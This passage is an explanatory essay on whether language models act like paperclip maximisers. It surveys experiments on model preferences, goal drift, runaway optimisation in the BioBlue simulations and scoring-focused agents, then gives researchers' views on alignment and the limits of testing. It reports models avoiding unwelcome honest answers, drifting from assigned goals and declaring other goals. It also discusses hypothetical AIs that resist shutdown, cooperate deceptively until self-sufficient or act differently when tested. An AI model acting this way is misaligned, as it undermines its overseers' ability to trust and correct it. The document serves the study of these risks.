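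Wang and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, went further and made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models picked the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. They preferred questions that let them reflect on abstract topics to almost anything real people had asked. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, picking them only about one time in seven when other things were equal. A value learner would choose questions by how much its answers would help, so it would tell someone that their business plan was hopeless if they needed to hear it.

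More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. On questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and circularity was −0.67. But some weaker models tended to choose whichever option came first (or second), which also produces circular preferences. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and only −0.25 for a set of office tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. So the trend towards coherence is probably real but smaller than it first appears.

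Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time with web search and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models covered more topics in a session. A single-minded maximiser would have spent the time on its goal, unless it suspected that someone was watching.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

A paperclip maximiser would also defend its goal, but language models seem much worse at this when the goal comes from a prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents in a simulated stock-trading job under pressure to pursue a competing goal. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal to some extent, and drifted more after working longer towards an intermediate aim. A strongly worded instruction at the start reduced the drift. In most runs, GPT-4o mini told the researchers that it had a goal other than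 the assigned one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Newer models generally resist this pressure better, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many still drift if their context contains earlier behaviour that served the wrong goal. In one test, newer models took over a job that GPT-4o mini had begun under pressure. Some continued to drift from the profit goal, and a more explicit instruction helped only certain models. Agents like these might be easier to correct than a maximiser, but they are also easier to divert from their goals, and one model's error can spread to the next.

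In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found drift that looks more like the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. One simulation required the model to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature, and both models mostly managed this. In another, they had to keep two independent quantities near 100. In some runs they did so for dozens of steps, then began pushing one quantity higher and higher.

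In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to one quantity, usually by 5 at a time. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. The simulation gave it a reward of 325 for that step and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess. The model's input included both figures and the full history of its actions.

In another simulation, the models divided ten units per step between two goods, each with diminishing rewards as it accumulated. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon stopped collecting the second good. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second, which earned about 254 points. An equal final split would have earned about 337, even before counting the penalty for imbalance.

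Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. The outcomes are similar, but an agent maximising its total reward would have stopped. GPT-4o mini might instead have been continuing the pattern of its own recent actions, which is one explanation they consider. That would make it a poor maximiser, but if the quantity had been a drug dose, the patient could have been harmed either way.

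They found the failures by reading logs and do not report how often each occurred. Both models were also weak by 2026 standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 19 on the capability index that Wang and colleagues use, compared with 57 for GPT 5.4, so newer models may no longer make these mistakes.

The *BioBlue* results also cannot settle the concern that Salib and Goldstein raised about models that learn to reason by being rewarded for correct answers, since neither model was trained that way. Such training might teach a model to care about the score itself. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in one test seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored.

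### What researchers conclude

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley writes that he has become less worried over the past five years or so, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. He also questions a common reason for pessimism, that people could motivate a superintelligence only by methods too clever for it to understand. He points out that hormones such as oxytocin still work on him even though he understands how they affect him.

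This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence always does away with motives, but it assumes that developers have already given the AI the right motives. Dearnaley guesses that alignment research is only 10–20% complete. He estimates that it has taken 3,600–27,000 person-years so far, compared with 15,000–30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. These figures come largely from rough chatbot estimates, so they indicate little more than scale. He expects superintelligence to arrive before the work is done, and he is not comfortable leaving AIs to align themselves unsupervised.

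Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic. He left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative research. He argues that developers can learn from many failures, because AI has improved smoothly and no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

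Other researchers quoted by Transformer accept much of the good news but expect the hardest part to come later. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones has worked better than he expected, but that much of this will stop working once models are far beyond human ability. The two sides disagree more about whether current methods will keep working than about today's models.

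In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the idea of a paperclip maximiser. He argues that living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves or die. Language models, he says, have no such need and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive to survive or dominate. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate a complete utility function for the real world, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of interacting variables. Just 300 yes-or-no variables have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

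The computing argument works against a machine that evaluates every possibility, but Arbital's maximiser only has to compare the plans it has generated. Chess also has far too many possible games to examine, yet chess programs beat every human by searching a few promising lines and estimating the rest. A paperclip count is also much easier to specify than everything humans value. Heylighen's claim that current models lack a biological drive to survive is stronger. But an AI could try to avoid shutdown because it had a task to finish, and a user could give it that task in a prompt. Wang and colleagues also found unprompted preferences in models, which is some evidence against his claim that models have no goals of their own.

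### Systems that could act irreversibly

Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on people surviving each failure and being able to correct it, and all these experiments met that condition. When a model chose badly, it wrote a weaker essay or ruined a simulation, and the researchers could start another run. No model had an option that would have killed everyone, so we can't tell from the results what a model would do with one.

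Good behaviour by an AI that still depends on people is also ambiguous evidence about its goals, because even a paperclip maximiser would have reason to cooperate until it was self-sufficient. The models that drifted from their goals within 100 steps probably could not have hidden a plan for years, but a more consistent successor might be able to.

More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their experiments, because it isn't obvious which answer a researcher would want when a model chooses between a shorter and a longer list of words to alphabetise. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a test of whether a model would seize control of a government, because the acceptable answer is obvious.

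Even if a model behaved honestly in tests, the tests could miss rare catastrophic choices. Suppose it made none in 8,400 trials, the number Zhou and Ackerman ran for their main comparison. Researchers could be 95% confident only that the chance of a catastrophic choice was below about 1 in 2,800 per trial. At that rate, a widely used system that faced 10,000 such choices would have a 97% chance of making at least one catastrophically. Running more trials would lower the limit, but only for choices like those in the test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects trouble to be especially likely when AIs become more powerful than humans, because they will then have many more possible actions, including ways of deceiving people.
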